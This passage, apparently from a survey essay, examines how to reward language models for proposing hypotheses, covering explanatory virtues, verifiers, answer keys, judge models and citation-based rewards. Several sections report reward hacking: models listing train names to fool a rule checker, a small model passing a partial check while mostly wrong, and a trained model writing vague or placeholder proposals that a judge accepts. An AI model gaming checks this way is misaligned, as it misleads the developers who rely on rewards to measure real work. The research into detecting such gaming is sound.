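Even if a developer solved all these problems and had an agreed score for explanatory quality, it would remain unclear what a model learned from it. Dellsén recounts that Darwin defended natural selection by arguing that "it can hardly be supposed that a false theory could explain" many classes of facts as satisfactorily as his did. On this view, explanatory virtues are signs of truth, while the opposing view holds that they only make a theory more useful or pleasant to work with.

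Van Fraassen, by contrast, thinks that simplicity and explanatory power give us reasons to use a theory, but no reason to believe what it implies about things we can't observe. One of his arguments is that a more informative theory has more ways to be wrong. "The patient has a bacterial infection" may explain more than "the patient has an infection", but it can't be more probable, because it can be true only if the second claim is also true. He also argued against raising the probability of good explanations above what Bayes's theorem assigns them, because someone who follows such a rule may accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss.

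Lipton distinguishes between the likeliest explanation, the most probable one, and the loveliest, the one that would give us the most understanding if it were true. The two can differ. It is very likely that opium makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power, but this explains almost nothing. A conspiracy theory may tie together dozens of puzzling facts and still be very unlikely. Lipton argues that loveliness is nevertheless a guide to likeliness, and that scientists use it to arrive at their probabilities. Because they use it to estimate priors and likelihoods, rather than to give a hypothesis extra probability afterwards, van Fraassen's betting argument does not apply to them.

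Lipton saw that this needs defending. People may disagree about which explanation is lovely, and even if they agree, we may wonder why the world should be the way that would give us the most understanding. He replied that scientists rank theories with the help of background theories, so if their rankings are reliable, those background theories must be roughly true. This would also reduce the worry that scientists are choosing from a bad lot. But van Fraassen can deny that the rankings are reliable about anything except what we observe, so the reply is unlikely to persuade someone who doesn't already trust scientists' judgement.

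The list of virtues is also open to dispute. In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, the philosopher of science Helen Longino asks what status such criteria have when we use them to choose between theories and the evidence doesn't settle the matter. She contrasts Kuhn's list with one that includes novelty in place of consistency with accepted theories, and variety among the things a theory posits in place of simplicity. A reward for Kuhn's virtues would penalise some of Longino's. To claim that either list is a better guide to truth, we need evidence beyond the fact that scientists admire its virtues.

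In some fields, we could look for such evidence. A developer could collect old hypotheses whose truth is now known, score them using only what people knew at the time, and check whether the high-scoring ones turned out to be true more often than lower-scoring ones that fitted the data equally well. In *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, Sankey defends the view that methodological norms deserve respect because they reliably lead to the truth, and this check would test their reliability directly. It would have to avoid hindsight, since a theory often looks simpler once textbooks have adopted its vocabulary. Even if the scores did well on settled cases, they might not do well on cases that evidence has never settled.

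If the explanatory virtues turn out to be useful but not evidence of truth, a developer may still want to reward them, but should do so when a model recommends what to test rather than when it judges what is true. Suppose one hypothesis has a probability of 0.5 and would take a year to test, while another has a probability of 0.3 and would take a day. A model asked which is more likely to be true should name the first, and a model asked which to test next should usually name the second. A single score that mixes probability with convenience would train the model to give the same answer to both questions, and users could not tell which one it had answered.

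## Rewards that check a hypothesis against data or an answer key

A developer without a trustworthy score for simplicity or plausibility can still reward what a program can check exactly. An extensional check tests whether a hypothesis, whatever its form, gives the right label for every listed case. The program can also compare the hypothesis with an answer key, the single hypothesis that a benchmark counts as correct, or score several of the model's hypotheses as a set. When two hypotheses fit all the data, an extensional check gives both full credit, matching an answer key gives credit to only one, and a set score rewards the model for finding both.

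### Listing the trains

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave language models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains, listing each train's cars and their features, such as colour. The models had to write a short logical rule that picks out the eastbound trains, for example that a train goes east if it has a red car. An extensional check applies the rule to every train and compares the results with the true labels.

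A model can pass this check without finding any rule, by writing that train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east, and so on. GPT-5-mini did this on some problems. GPT-5 once disguised such a list as a rule, writing that a train goes east if it contains one of several cars identified by name.

To catch such answers, Helff and colleagues checked each answer a second time after renaming every train and car but keeping its colour and other features the same. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails because they no longer refer to anything. Helff and colleagues counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the first check and failed the second.

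They tried this on 1,000 tasks at 20 levels of difficulty. These are approximate results for some of OpenAI's models, which date from 2024 and 2025:

| Model | Solved with a genuine rule | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82% | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini, high reasoning effort | 80% | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 68% | 32 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 55% | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 47% | 368 |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 0 |

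GPT-5-mini took more shortcuts the longer it reasoned. Helff and colleagues suggest that models may use the extra computation to find and exploit weaknesses in the verifier. That may partly explain the increase, but GPT-5-mini also solved far more tasks without shortcuts at high effort than at low effort, and this gain was about three times as large as the increase in shortcuts.

The models together also took more shortcuts on the ten harder levels (458) than on the ten easier ones (40). GPT-5-nano took most of these, but the pattern holds without it. The models seem to have turned to listing mostly when they could not find a rule.

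The models that Helff and colleagues classed as trained without RLVR took no shortcuts, although the researchers had to presume how OpenAI had trained its models. RLVR doesn't always lead to shortcuts. Olmo-3 32B, an open model trained with RLVR, took none, while Olmo-3.1, which had a longer run of the same training, took 13.

Comparisons between finished models can't show what caused the shortcuts, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model for about 500 steps each, changing only the verifier. One copy was rewarded using the extensional check, and its scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. Its extensional score then kept rising while its score under renaming levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. The other copy was rewarded using the renamed tasks, and its gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence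 that the extensional check caused the shortcuts, though it comes from one kind of task and one fairly small model.

### What renaming leaves open

The renaming test adds the requirement that a rule may mention the features of objects but not particular objects. A program can enforce this without knowing the right rule, but the test does not help to choose between rules that pass it.

Helff and colleagues explain the task with an example of only two trains. One has a red car and goes east, and the other has a blue car and goes west. The rules "a train goes east if it has a red car" and "a train goes east if it has no blue car" both fit these trains. Both still fit after any renaming, but they predict different directions for a train whose only car is green. A rule like "all emeralds are grue" would also still fit after renaming, if the time when someone first observes an emerald counts as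 one of its features.

A model could even list the eastbound trains without naming them, by describing every car of each one in full. The list would pass both checks as long as no westbound train matched a description. A developer could prevent this by limiting the length of a rule, which requires a measure of simplicity, or by testing the rule on new trains, which would rarely match any of the descriptions.

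The requirement can also exclude true hypotheses. Suppose every sample made with one batch of an enzyme fails, and nothing else in the records distinguishes that batch. The natural hypothesis is that the batch is spoiled. If the verifier renamed the batches, it would reject that hypothesis as a shortcut. The renaming test is therefore better suited to finding general rules than to finding the cause of a particular event.

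### Wrong answers that earn the reward

Helff and colleagues could repair their verifier because they knew what kind of answer it wrongly accepted. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that a developer cannot, in general, learn this from the training record, even if it contains every prompt, answer and reward. The same verifier could accept only correct answers in one situation and some wrong answers in another. If the rewards are the same in both, the model receives the same updates and the training records are identical, so no program can determine from the record alone whether the verifier accepted wrong answers.

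Underdetermination applies to the model as well as to the trains. The record supports both the hypothesis that the model has learned the task and the hypothesis that it has learned to pass the check. Deciding between them requires information about correctness that does not come from the verifier.

Moya and colleagues show that a model can learn to pass an incomplete check while getting almost every answer wrong. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending, and they had earlier trained the model on examples that included copied hints. By the end, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the answers, but only 2.2 percent were correct. They then audited accepted answers during training and used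 the results to push the model away from the wrong ones. This raised the share of correct answers to 97.2 percent when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2 percent when they audited a quarter of them.

They designed this experiment to invite cheating, so the collapse is not typical. The repair also depends on an auditor who knows the right answer. That answer is easy to know with digits, but an auditor who has only the patient records can't determine which of the three causal graphs for fatigue is true.

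Wrongly accepted answers sometimes do little harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained pairs of small coding models that differed only in the tests their programs had to pass. One model in each pair was trained with the original tests, about three per task, and the other with about a hundred additional tests per task instead. Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance. After 400 steps, the models trained with more tests were only 0.20 percentage points better on new tasks, and the data make a difference above 0.75 points unlikely. Yet many faulty programs had passed the original tests and been rewarded. Inspection showed that about 48 percent of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the additional tests were actually wrong. The share of faulty programs did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes.

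Part of the explanation may be that a model that learns to list trains can pass every task that way, while each set of weak tests lets through different bugs, so there is less of a general trick to learn. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training, and the gap that Helff and colleagues found took about 250 steps to appear. For scientific rewards, the most worrying flaws are probably those that a model can exploit in the same way across many problems.

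Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, recommends testing a verifier with deliberately wrong answers before training. In one test, an open-source mathematics checker accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong, while a stricter one accepted none. The stricter checker could read only 76 of the 100 answers, while the first could read 90. Neither rejected a correct answer, but Ray warns that very strict verifiers may do so. An answer key is about as strict as a verifier can be, which is a serious drawback when judging hypotheses.

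### The cost of an answer key

*GEAR* measures this drawback on four benchmarks in which a hypothesis is a short program that turns inputs into outputs, for example by rearranging a list of numbers or recolouring a grid. The researchers took 100 puzzles from each benchmark and varied the number of examples shown, up to four, which gave 1,500 problems. Nine language models proposed hypotheses for each problem until they had produced three bad ones. A hypothesis counted as bad if its program would not run, contradicted an example or largely repeated an earlier hypothesis.

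The models wrote 50,340 hypotheses, of which 17,835 fitted all the examples they had seen. About 80 percent of these 17,835 failed on hidden examples, so the benchmarks' answer keys would count them as wrong. The hidden examples also did not always single out one hypothesis. In a benchmark about which objects switch something on, the hypotheses that passed four hidden examples still made about 1.5 different predictions per input on average.

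Suppose a model trained with GRPO writes ten hypotheses. Five contradict the data, five fit it, and the answer key accepts one. The accepted hypothesis gets an advantage of +3, and the other nine each get about −0.33. Training therefore discourages all nine equally, even though four of them fit the data. The INABHYD benchmark had the same problem with a rule about "dalpists" that explained the observations just as well as the official rule did.

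A defender of answer keys can reply that a hidden example is evidence like any other. One rule generated all the examples in a puzzle, so a hypothesis that fails a hidden example is not that rule. The model may have reasoned well and been unlucky, but over thousands of puzzles the luck averages out, and the model learns which kinds of hypothesis are usually right.

This is a good defence when new problems resemble the old ones. But the model will pick up the biases of whoever made the puzzles, as with the data sets generated by low-degree polynomials. In science, a model trained with an answer key built from settled cases would learn which hypotheses have succeeded in the past, which may be worth learning, but a key for an unsettled case only records what someone believes.

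### Scoring a set of hypotheses

The researchers behind *GEAR* propose to do without the key. They ask a model for several hypotheses and score them in three ways:

- Consistency: does each hypothesis fit every example?
- Generalizability: on what share of new inputs does each consistent hypothesis make a prediction?
- Diversity: how much do the predictions of the consistent hypotheses differ?

Their example has three observations, in which the inputs 1, 10 and 100 all give the output 1. A table that merely records these three pairs is consistent. So are the rules "reverse the digits" (since 001 is 1), "divide the number by itself" and "always answer 1". The following table shows their predictions for four new inputs:

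| Hypothesis | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded pairs only | none | none | none | none | 0 of 4 |
| Reverse the digits | 0 | 2 | none | none | 2 of 4 |
| Divide by itself | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 4 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 of 4 |

"Always 1" is the most general on this list because it covers every input. But the ranking depends on which inputs the developer includes. If the inputs were pieces of text, reversal would work on all of them and division on none.

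There are two measures of diversity. Let $P_f$ be the set of pairs that hypothesis *f* produces on a list of inputs *S*, each pair consisting of an input and the prediction for it. The first measure, γ, is the average number of different predictions per input across all the hypotheses in the set:

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{|S|}\,\Big|\bigcup_f P_f\Big|$$

The second, β, is the average over all pairs of hypotheses *f* and *g* of

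$$1 - \frac{|P_f \cap P_g|}{|P_f \cup P_g|}$$

"Always 1" and "divide by itself" agree wherever both make a prediction, so γ is 1 and β is 0.25. "Always 1" and "reverse the digits" never agree on these inputs, so γ is 1.5 and β is 1. The second pair therefore ranks higher on the set score.

It is reasonable to want varied hypotheses from a model. A more varied list is more likely to include the true hypothesis, which reduces the danger of choosing the best of a bad lot. Disagreements between the hypotheses also show which experiment to run next, as they did with the three causal graphs.

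However, covering many inputs and disagreeing with other hypotheses does not make a hypothesis more likely to be true. Consider the hypothesis "answer 1 for the inputs 1, 10 and 100, and 2 for everything else", and its rivals that answer 3, 4 or 5 for everything else. Each fits the observations and covers every input, and no two agree on any new input, so a set of them gets the highest possible score on all three criteria. But each only repeats the recorded pairs and adds an arbitrary answer for all other inputs, much like the list of eastbound trains. None of the scores measures plausibility, although *GEAR* describes them as rising only when a model produces new, plausible hypotheses.

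The case for rewarding coverage draws on Popper, who valued broad claims because they give us more chances to refute them. A hypothesis that survives many tests deserves some credit, but the generalizability score rewards a hypothesis before anyone has tested its new predictions.

The researchers offer some evidence that their score is related to success. When they compared two consistent hypotheses for the same problem, the one with the higher score was usually more likely to pass the hidden examples. But their procedure favoured this result. The score rewards a hypothesis for differing from others already on the list, and they had discarded every list that contained a passing hypothesis, so hypotheses were rewarded for differing from ones known to fail.

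They also used the scores to train three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The method was direct preference optimization, which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely. They preferred programs that ran to programs that did not, then consistent hypotheses to inconsistent ones, and finally, among consistent hypotheses, those with higher scores for coverage and diversity. The table gives the models' accuracy on new problems, with three hypotheses allowed per problem:

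| Model | Before training | Consistency only | Coverage and diversity only | All three preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 2.8% | 2.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.8% | 8.6% | 6.5% | 9.5% |
| NextCoder-7B | 5.5% | 8.0% | 4.9% | 9.2% |

All three models improved without seeing any answer key, though they still failed on more than 90 percent of the problems. Much of Llama's improvement probably came from learning to write programs that run, since the share of its answers in the required format rose from 15 to 97 percent. Training on consistency alone helped every model, but training on coverage and diversity alone made Qwen and NextCoder slightly less accurate. Combining these rewards worked best, so diversity may be useful once a model can fit the data, but there is little reason from these results to reward it by itself.

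### Puzzles with a known cause

Few researchers have used reinforcement learning for abduction. Salimi and colleagues found that the early examples deal mainly with knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. One system, RLF-KG, rewards a hypothesis for the overlap between the facts it implies and the facts observed. If a hypothesis implies four facts, and three of them are among the five observed, the two sets share three of six different facts, so the overlap is 0.5. A hypothesis therefore scores lower for implying anything that nobody has observed. The hypothesis that Neptune exists would have scored lower for implying a planet that no one had yet seen, whereas *GEAR* would reward it for the extra prediction.

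Other researchers train models on puzzles whose hidden cause they chose themselves, so they always have a correct answer key. In *Beyond 'Aha!'*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated separate puzzles for deduction, induction and abduction and trained a copy of the same model on each kind with GRPO. A correct answer earned 2 points, and correct formatting earned 1 more. They then tested the models on seven benchmarks in mathematics, coding and science.

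Training on the abduction puzzles raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 35.3 to 36.5 percent and that of a 32-billion-parameter model from 44.6 to 46.6 percent. Training on the deduction puzzles instead raised the scores to 36.7 and 48.1 percent. Hu and colleagues also combined the three trained copies by taking a weighted sum of their parameters, and the best mixture gave deduction a weight of 1.0 and abduction only 0.1. They acknowledge that abduction contributed less than deduction and suggest that the task or its reward may need work.

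The task seems to be at fault. In the published examples, the model receives some rules, some known facts and a few goals, and has to work out whether each goal is reachable from the facts. This is a deductive question, even if working backwards from the goal is a good way to answer it. The task also allows a shortcut. In the easiest example, two of the three goals do not appear in any rule, so recognizing that they are unreachable takes no reasoning. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) reused these puzzles in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* and found that models simply checked whether the goals appeared in the premises.

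Cao and colleagues changed the task so that the model had to find which facts would make a goal true. They trained two models to imitate worked solutions, without reinforcement learning. Training on abduction still transferred worst. On a set of detective stories, where one would expect abduction to help most, the best Qwen model trained on abduction got 38.6 percent right, compared with 44.5 percent for the best one trained on deduction.

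Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, used a task closer to ordinary abduction. Their program generates stories in which objects change hands and leaves out an event or a starting fact, which the model has to recover. A right answer earns 0.2, plus another 0.8 if the model's steps match the program's own solution, and a wrong answer earns nothing. Most of the reward therefore depends on checking the model's reasoning against a second answer key.

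Zhu and colleagues trained a very small model (107 million parameters) on stories of selected lengths and complexities, then tested it on those and others. On deduction, induction and analogy, the model kept about 50 to 70 percent of its improvement from reinforcement learning when tested on stories outside its training range. On abduction, it did worse on those stories, on average, than before reinforcement learning. They ran each version of the training only once, but larger versions of the model were also weakest at abduction. The three best general-purpose models they tested, from early 2026, were weakest at abduction too, scoring about 26 percent on it and over 80 percent on deduction. The scoring required matching steps as well as a matching answer, so these models may have recovered more of the missing events than they got credit for.

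RLVR may still be able to teach abduction, since *CEDAR-GRPO*, which adds scores for the reasoning process, improved performance on tasks outside its training. But even a model that mastered these puzzles would not have faced the underdetermination found in science. The maker of a puzzle decides what can happen in its world, supplies only true clues and includes no instruments that could fail. If a story shows Alice with a ball and later shows Dave with it, the missing event must be one of the few kinds that the program can generate. Outside the puzzle, Alice may have sold the ball, lent it or lost it in the park, or the witness may have confused two balls.

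A puzzle can still have several solutions, as the INABHYD example did, but if its world is small enough, a program can try every possible cause and discard the puzzle when more than one fits. Astronomers in 1860 could not have tried every possible explanation for Mercury's orbit, because no list of explanations would have included general relativity. Solving these puzzles is more like diagnosing a machine with known parts, such as an automated laboratory, where an engineer can list most of the faults that might explain a bad reading.

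The developer could also keep the puzzles with several solutions and change the reward. Since the program has a list of every cause that fits the clues, it can give full credit only to a model that names all of them and nothing else. This would reward a model for recognizing that several causes fit, instead of for guessing which one is in the answer key. An arbitrary hypothesis that disagrees with the others would earn nothing unless it were on the list, and someone would have to decide beforehand what belongs there.

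## Rewards from judge models, citations and peer review

When nobody can list the possible causes in advance, a program has nothing to compare a hypothesis with, so developers turn judgements into numerical rewards. These judgements have come from larger language models, researchers who cite a paper, conference reviewers and individual scientists. Models do learn from such rewards, but it is often unclear what they have learned to produce.

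### Marks for reasoning

*CEDAR-GRPO* keeps an answer key and adds two marks for the reasoning behind the answer. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, awards both. To mark coverage, it lists the details in the problem and works out what share of them the reasoning explicitly connects to the chosen hypothesis. To mark direction, it gives 1 to reasoning that moves from the evidence to an explanation, 0 to reasoning that assumes an explanation and checks whether it predicts the evidence, and 0.5 to a mixture. The reward is the average of these two marks and a 1 or 0 for correctness:

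$$R = \frac{r_{\text{cor}} + r_{\text{cov}} + r_{\text{dir}}}{3}$$

The developers trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 1,920 problems and tested them on 11 other tasks, including murder mysteries, medical questions and faulty programs. Scores rose by 7.4 points on average over the original models, and by 2.7 points over copies rewarded only for correct answers. Rewards for correct answers alone therefore produced nearly two thirds of the gain. When the developers trained two of the models on deductive and general reasoning problems instead, average scores fell slightly.

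Equal weights are as much a choice as any other way of weighing Kuhn's values. A correct answer with no marks for reasoning earns 1/3, while a wrong answer with full marks for reasoning earns 2/3. If a group contained only these two answers, GRPO would train the model towards the wrong one. Since accuracy rose on every task, this can't have done much harm here, but it could matter more if a model learned to tailor its reasoning to the judge.

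The direction mark is hard to defend. The judge's instructions describe assuming an explanation and checking its predictions as "a core logical flaw". Einstein did this when he calculated what general relativity implied for Mercury's orbit and compared the result with observation. Peirce's schema also relies on what would follow if the hypothesis were true. The prompt in one of the training sets tells the model to add the possible cause to the premises and reason forward to the phenomenon, which is close to what the judge penalizes.

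The developers considered five other measures and used none of them as rewards. They worried especially about counting self-corrections and words like "probably", because a model could raise both counts with sham corrections and constant hedging. Coverage seems safer, though a model could still learn to add a clause tying each detail to its answer, however weak the connection.

They later used a different judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, to assess one trained model's reasoning, and found that the trained model considered more alternatives and ruled out more of them. They acknowledge a possible circularity, since judge models supplied both the reward and this evidence. The accuracy figures avoid this problem because programs computed them from answer keys.

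But an answer key can also contain a judgement of plausibility. In one test question, Brad gazes into a fountain downtown and then walks away whistling happily. The two possible explanations are that he made a wish on a shooting star or that he made one with a penny, and the key marks the penny as correct. A model trained with rewards only for correct answers chose the star, arguing that Brad saw the star's reflection in the water. The *CEDAR-GRPO* model chose the penny because people often throw coins into fountains.

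One of the training sets has the same format as the fountain question, with an event and two possible causes. In the fountain question, the penny is surely the more likely cause, but nothing in the story rules out the star. The answer key records what people find plausible, given what they know about fountains. The program only checks whether the model's answer matches the key, so the reward depends on the judgement of whoever wrote the key. This works well for fountains, because nearly everyone agrees about them, but not for disputed scientific hypotheses.

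### Citations as a verdict

Tong and colleagues used citations as a record of the judgement of many scientists. They built 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers, matching papers by field and date so that one paper in each pair had many more citations than the other. They then trained judge models with GRPO to predict the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. In testing, a prediction counted as correct only if the judge chose the more cited paper whichever of the two was shown first, so random guessing would score about 25 percent. Their best judge reached 82.7 percent, up from 69.7 before training and slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 81.6.

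The judge did equally well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended. Versions trained only on computer science also improved in mathematics and physics. Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same faculty member to check that the judges had not simply learned which authors and universities attract citations. The gains from training persisted in this comparison.

They then used a smaller judge to train a second model to propose research ideas. For each published paper, the model writes several follow-up ideas, and the judge compares every idea with every other. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. If the judge ranks four ideas consistently, they earn 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. These rewards only measure how the ideas rank against one another, so the bad-lot objection applies to them.

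To test the trained model, Tong and colleagues had three other language models decide by majority vote which ideas had more potential impact. The trained model's ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5 percent of the time. In a control, the reward came from a judge that had never trained on citations, and the resulting model still won 73.0 percent of the time. Equal models would each win half the time, so roughly three quarters of the improvement did not depend on citation training. That portion may have come from learning what language models in general rate highly.

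Nobody carried out any of the ideas, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that votes by language models may not reflect an idea's real impact. The experiment shows that a model can learn to score well with judge models it did not train with, but not that scientists would cite the resulting papers, which is what the original judge learned to predict.

### Is quality one quantity?

In *IDEAREWARD*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges of research ideas agree with several kinds of human verdict. They used a language model to reduce papers to short anonymous proposals, each with a title, question, motivation, method and experiment plan. Some pairs of proposals matched an accepted conference submission with a rejected one, and others matched a paper with a less cited one on a similar topic. For another 100 pairs, two experts chose the better proposal. Half of these pairs matched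 a human idea with one written by a language model, and the other half matched two model-written ideas.

Of 23 existing judges, the best reached 62.8 percent on the review-based pairs and 60.6 percent on the citation-based pairs, where guessing would score 50. Xin and colleagues then trained their own judge on 19,670 pairs drawn from reviews, citations and artificial comparisons. It reached 67.8 and 72.4 percent. The table compares it with four of the others:

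| Judge | Review pairs | Citation pairs | Human idea or model idea | Two model ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM, a general reward model | 50.3% | 43.7% | 12% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 79% | 82% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 62.8% | 57.6% | 81% | 91% |
| Tong and colleagues' judge | 51.6% | 60.6% | 20% | 52% |
| Xin and colleagues' judge | 67.8% | 72.4% | 98% | 94% |

The citation-trained judge was the best of the 23 at predicting citations, but it did little better than guessing on reviews. When choosing between a human idea and a model's, it agreed with the experts only 20 percent of the time. If all these verdicts measured the same quality with some random error, a judge that predicted one well would predict the others at least somewhat well. Random error would also bring agreement closer to 50 percent, so the judge must be responding to something the experts disliked. Xin and colleagues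 think that general reward models like PairRM do badly on these pairs because they favour model-written text.

If a judge picks the better of two ideas with probability *a* and its errors are random, the learning signal is multiplied by 2*a* − 1. (This is the earlier formula for *J*, with both error rates equal to 1 − *a*.) At 62.8 percent accuracy, about a quarter of the signal remains, and at 51.6 percent, about 3 percent remains. At 20 percent, the factor is −0.6, so training would move a model away from the ideas that experts prefer. Real errors follow patterns, which the model could also learn.

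However, Tong and colleagues report a very different result for reviews. The citation-trained judge predicted which of two conference submissions had the higher review score 88.5 percent of the time, even with the stricter rule about order. The two tests used different pairs, so the figures need not conflict. The results may differ because Tong and colleagues' judge read the original titles and abstracts, which often include results and promote the work, while Xin and colleagues had removed the results and rewritten everything in a common format. If so, much of what the judge had learned to recognize was in the presentation or the findings rather than in the idea. Giving the judge both versions of the same papers could test this.

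Xin and colleagues' own judge gives each proposal a single score, which predicts reviews, citations and experts' choices better than any of the 23 other judges does. These verdicts are therefore compatible enough for one score to predict all of them to some extent. The judge's near-perfect result on human and model ideas may partly reflect style, since its training data also included human ideas paired with model-written ones, but Xin and colleagues report analyses that count against it relying on simple shortcuts.

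It is unclear what this number measures. In a pilot with 200 cases, people's preferences between the bare ideas matched the papers' outcomes 84.5 percent of the time, so even a perfect predictor of reviews and citations would sometimes rank the ideas differently than people do. The rankings can differ because a good idea can lead to a badly written paper or a failed experiment.

Individual scientists also disagree with one another. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, asked three language models and two PhD researchers to rate the same 2,000 ideas, and trained a separate reward model on each set of ratings. The table shows how often some of these reward models correctly predicted which of two ideas a given rater preferred:

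| Reward model trained on the ratings of | Claude Haiku 4.5's preferences | Researcher 1's preferences | Researcher 2's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.7% | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 54.4% | 45.8% |
| Researcher 1 | 71.7% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Researcher 2 | 60.0% | 74.7% | 80.0% |

A reward model trained on Gemini's ratings predicted Haiku's preferences almost as well as one trained on Haiku's own ratings, although different companies make Gemini and Haiku. Neither reward model predicted the second researcher's preferences much better than guessing. The researchers' preferences were closer to each other's than to the language models'. Two people are a small sample, and the reward models trained on language models' ratings also received a literature review, which may explain part of the difference. But if language models share preferences that scientists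 do not, a panel of three models, like the one Tong and colleagues used, provides much less than three independent judgments.

Gu and colleagues respond by training a separate idea generator for each researcher. In two sets of 30 comparisons with ideas from GPT-4.1, the researchers preferred their own generator's ideas 19 and 17 times, margins small enough to be due to chance. The approach at least makes clear whose judgement the reward represents, so people are unlikely to mistake it for a measure of truth.

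### Pleasing the judge

A judge that agrees with experts on existing ideas may stop agreeing with them once a model trains against it. Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) describe this happening in *Debate as Reward*, while they were building a reward for research ideas. They took highly rated papers from two machine learning conferences and used language models to extract the research question and main idea from each. The model in training is given only the question and proposes a method. A judge model compares the proposal with the original paper's idea and gives a reward of 1 if the core methods match. The conference reviewers therefore indirectly choose which ideas count as correct answers, because their ratings determine which papers are used.

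The model in training found several ways to earn this reward without a good idea. Some proposals were extremely long, some were vague enough to match almost anything, and others contained a lot of irrelevant detail. Some consisted of placeholders such as "... the answer part ...". The judge had the question and the paper's abstract, so it filled in the missing idea itself, decided that it matched the abstract, and awarded a 1.

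Salimi and colleagues tested more than fifty ways of instructing the judge, using 177 examples that seven experts had labelled. They found that 85 percent of the proposals that a single judge accepted were good. In the final version, two copies of gpt-oss-120b analyse the proposal and challenge each other's conclusions, and a third decides. In the test, this panel accepted none of the bad proposals but only 30 percent of the good ones.

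They prefer this trade because a wrongly accepted proposal can teach the model a trick, while a wrongly rejected one mostly slows learning. That is reasonable if the rejections are random, but they acknowledge that their reward may favour ideas that resemble well-known work. Even a perfect panel would give 0 to a better solution that differed from the published one. *GEAR* measured this effect on small puzzles. The 177 examples came from earlier training runs, so they can't show that a model would find no new tricks.

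Experts in artificial intelligence then rated ideas for 30 open questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The trained model averaged 3.43 for novelty, compared with 2.83 for the original model, and 3.38 for effectiveness, compared with 2.93. It scored slightly lower on feasibility. These human ratings are better evidence than a vote by other models. But the trained model wrote ten ideas per question and submitted the one it rated most novel, and the original model does not seem to have done the same, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from training.

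Novelty is particularly hard for judge models to assess. Xin and colleagues gave four systems 50 ideas taken from published papers. The systems rated between 42 and 100 percent of them as novel. One system found the original paper for 80 percent of the ideas and still gave every idea a high novelty score. A model trained against this system could get high novelty scores by repeating published work.

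Language models that act as judges also tend to favour their own output. This does not happen in every setting, since GPT-5.5 agreed with Xin and colleagues' experts on 79 percent of the pairs with one human idea and one model idea. But it is a serious risk when a model judges a copy of itself, because training would then strengthen whatever habits the two share.

To limit the effect of style, Gu and colleagues have another model rewrite each idea in neutral language before their reward model scores it, removing promotional phrases and unsupported certainty. A separate judge deducts marks for problems such as misrepresenting earlier work or proposing a study that nobody could carry out. They also trained one version without the separate judge and one without the rewriting, and had GPT-5.6 Terra, whose preferences they were trying to match, compare each with the full system. The version without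 the separate judge lost 69 of 76 comparisons, and the version without rewriting lost 45. So although the reward model had been carefully trained on Terra's ratings, its predictions needed outside correction once another model was trained against it.

### Forecasting the experiment

A developer can avoid questions of taste by asking which idea will work better in an experiment. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) describes a dataset of 11,488 pairs of methods collected from public leaderboards, most of them for language tasks. A model reads a research goal and descriptions of two methods, then predicts which one scored higher. It gains 3 points for a correct prediction and loses 3 for a wrong one, with a small bonus or penalty for format.

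Each benchmark's creators decided what it should measure, but the results determine the winner, regardless of anyone's opinion of the idea. An 8-billion-parameter model trained by imitation to name the winner scored 77.1 percent, a version trained with reinforcement learning to reason first scored 71.35 percent, and GPT-5 scored 61.1 percent. As in Tong and colleagues' tests, a model had to answer correctly with the two ideas shown in both orders, so guessing would score about 25 percent.

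The trained models learned something about which methods tend to succeed, but this knowledge transferred unevenly. On benchmarks outside language processing, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, their accuracy fell to between 41 and 49 percent, close to GPT-5's 46 percent. On an independent set of pairs from other researchers, the best version reached 67.5 percent.

The reasoning was less reliable than the predictions. One version stopped giving reasons partway through training and produced only the answer in the required format. When Mule and colleagues penalized short responses, it repeated the same three or four sentences. Showing the model examples of good reasoning before reinforcement learning helped, but with one training method the explanations still became superficial. For example, the model would say that an idea was better because it was more recent, although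 the descriptions contained no dates. The reward depended only on the prediction and the format, so it did not favor good explanations.

This approach comes closer than the others to rewarding a model for being right about the world, but it is limited to fields where researchers have already run many comparable experiments. Mule and colleagues suggest that their models could shortlist ideas for testing, but they have not yet tried this in a full research process. If a developer used the forecasts to reward new ideas, the reward would again be a prediction rather than a result, and it would be least reliable for ideas unlike anything on the leaderboards.

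### Merit or fashion

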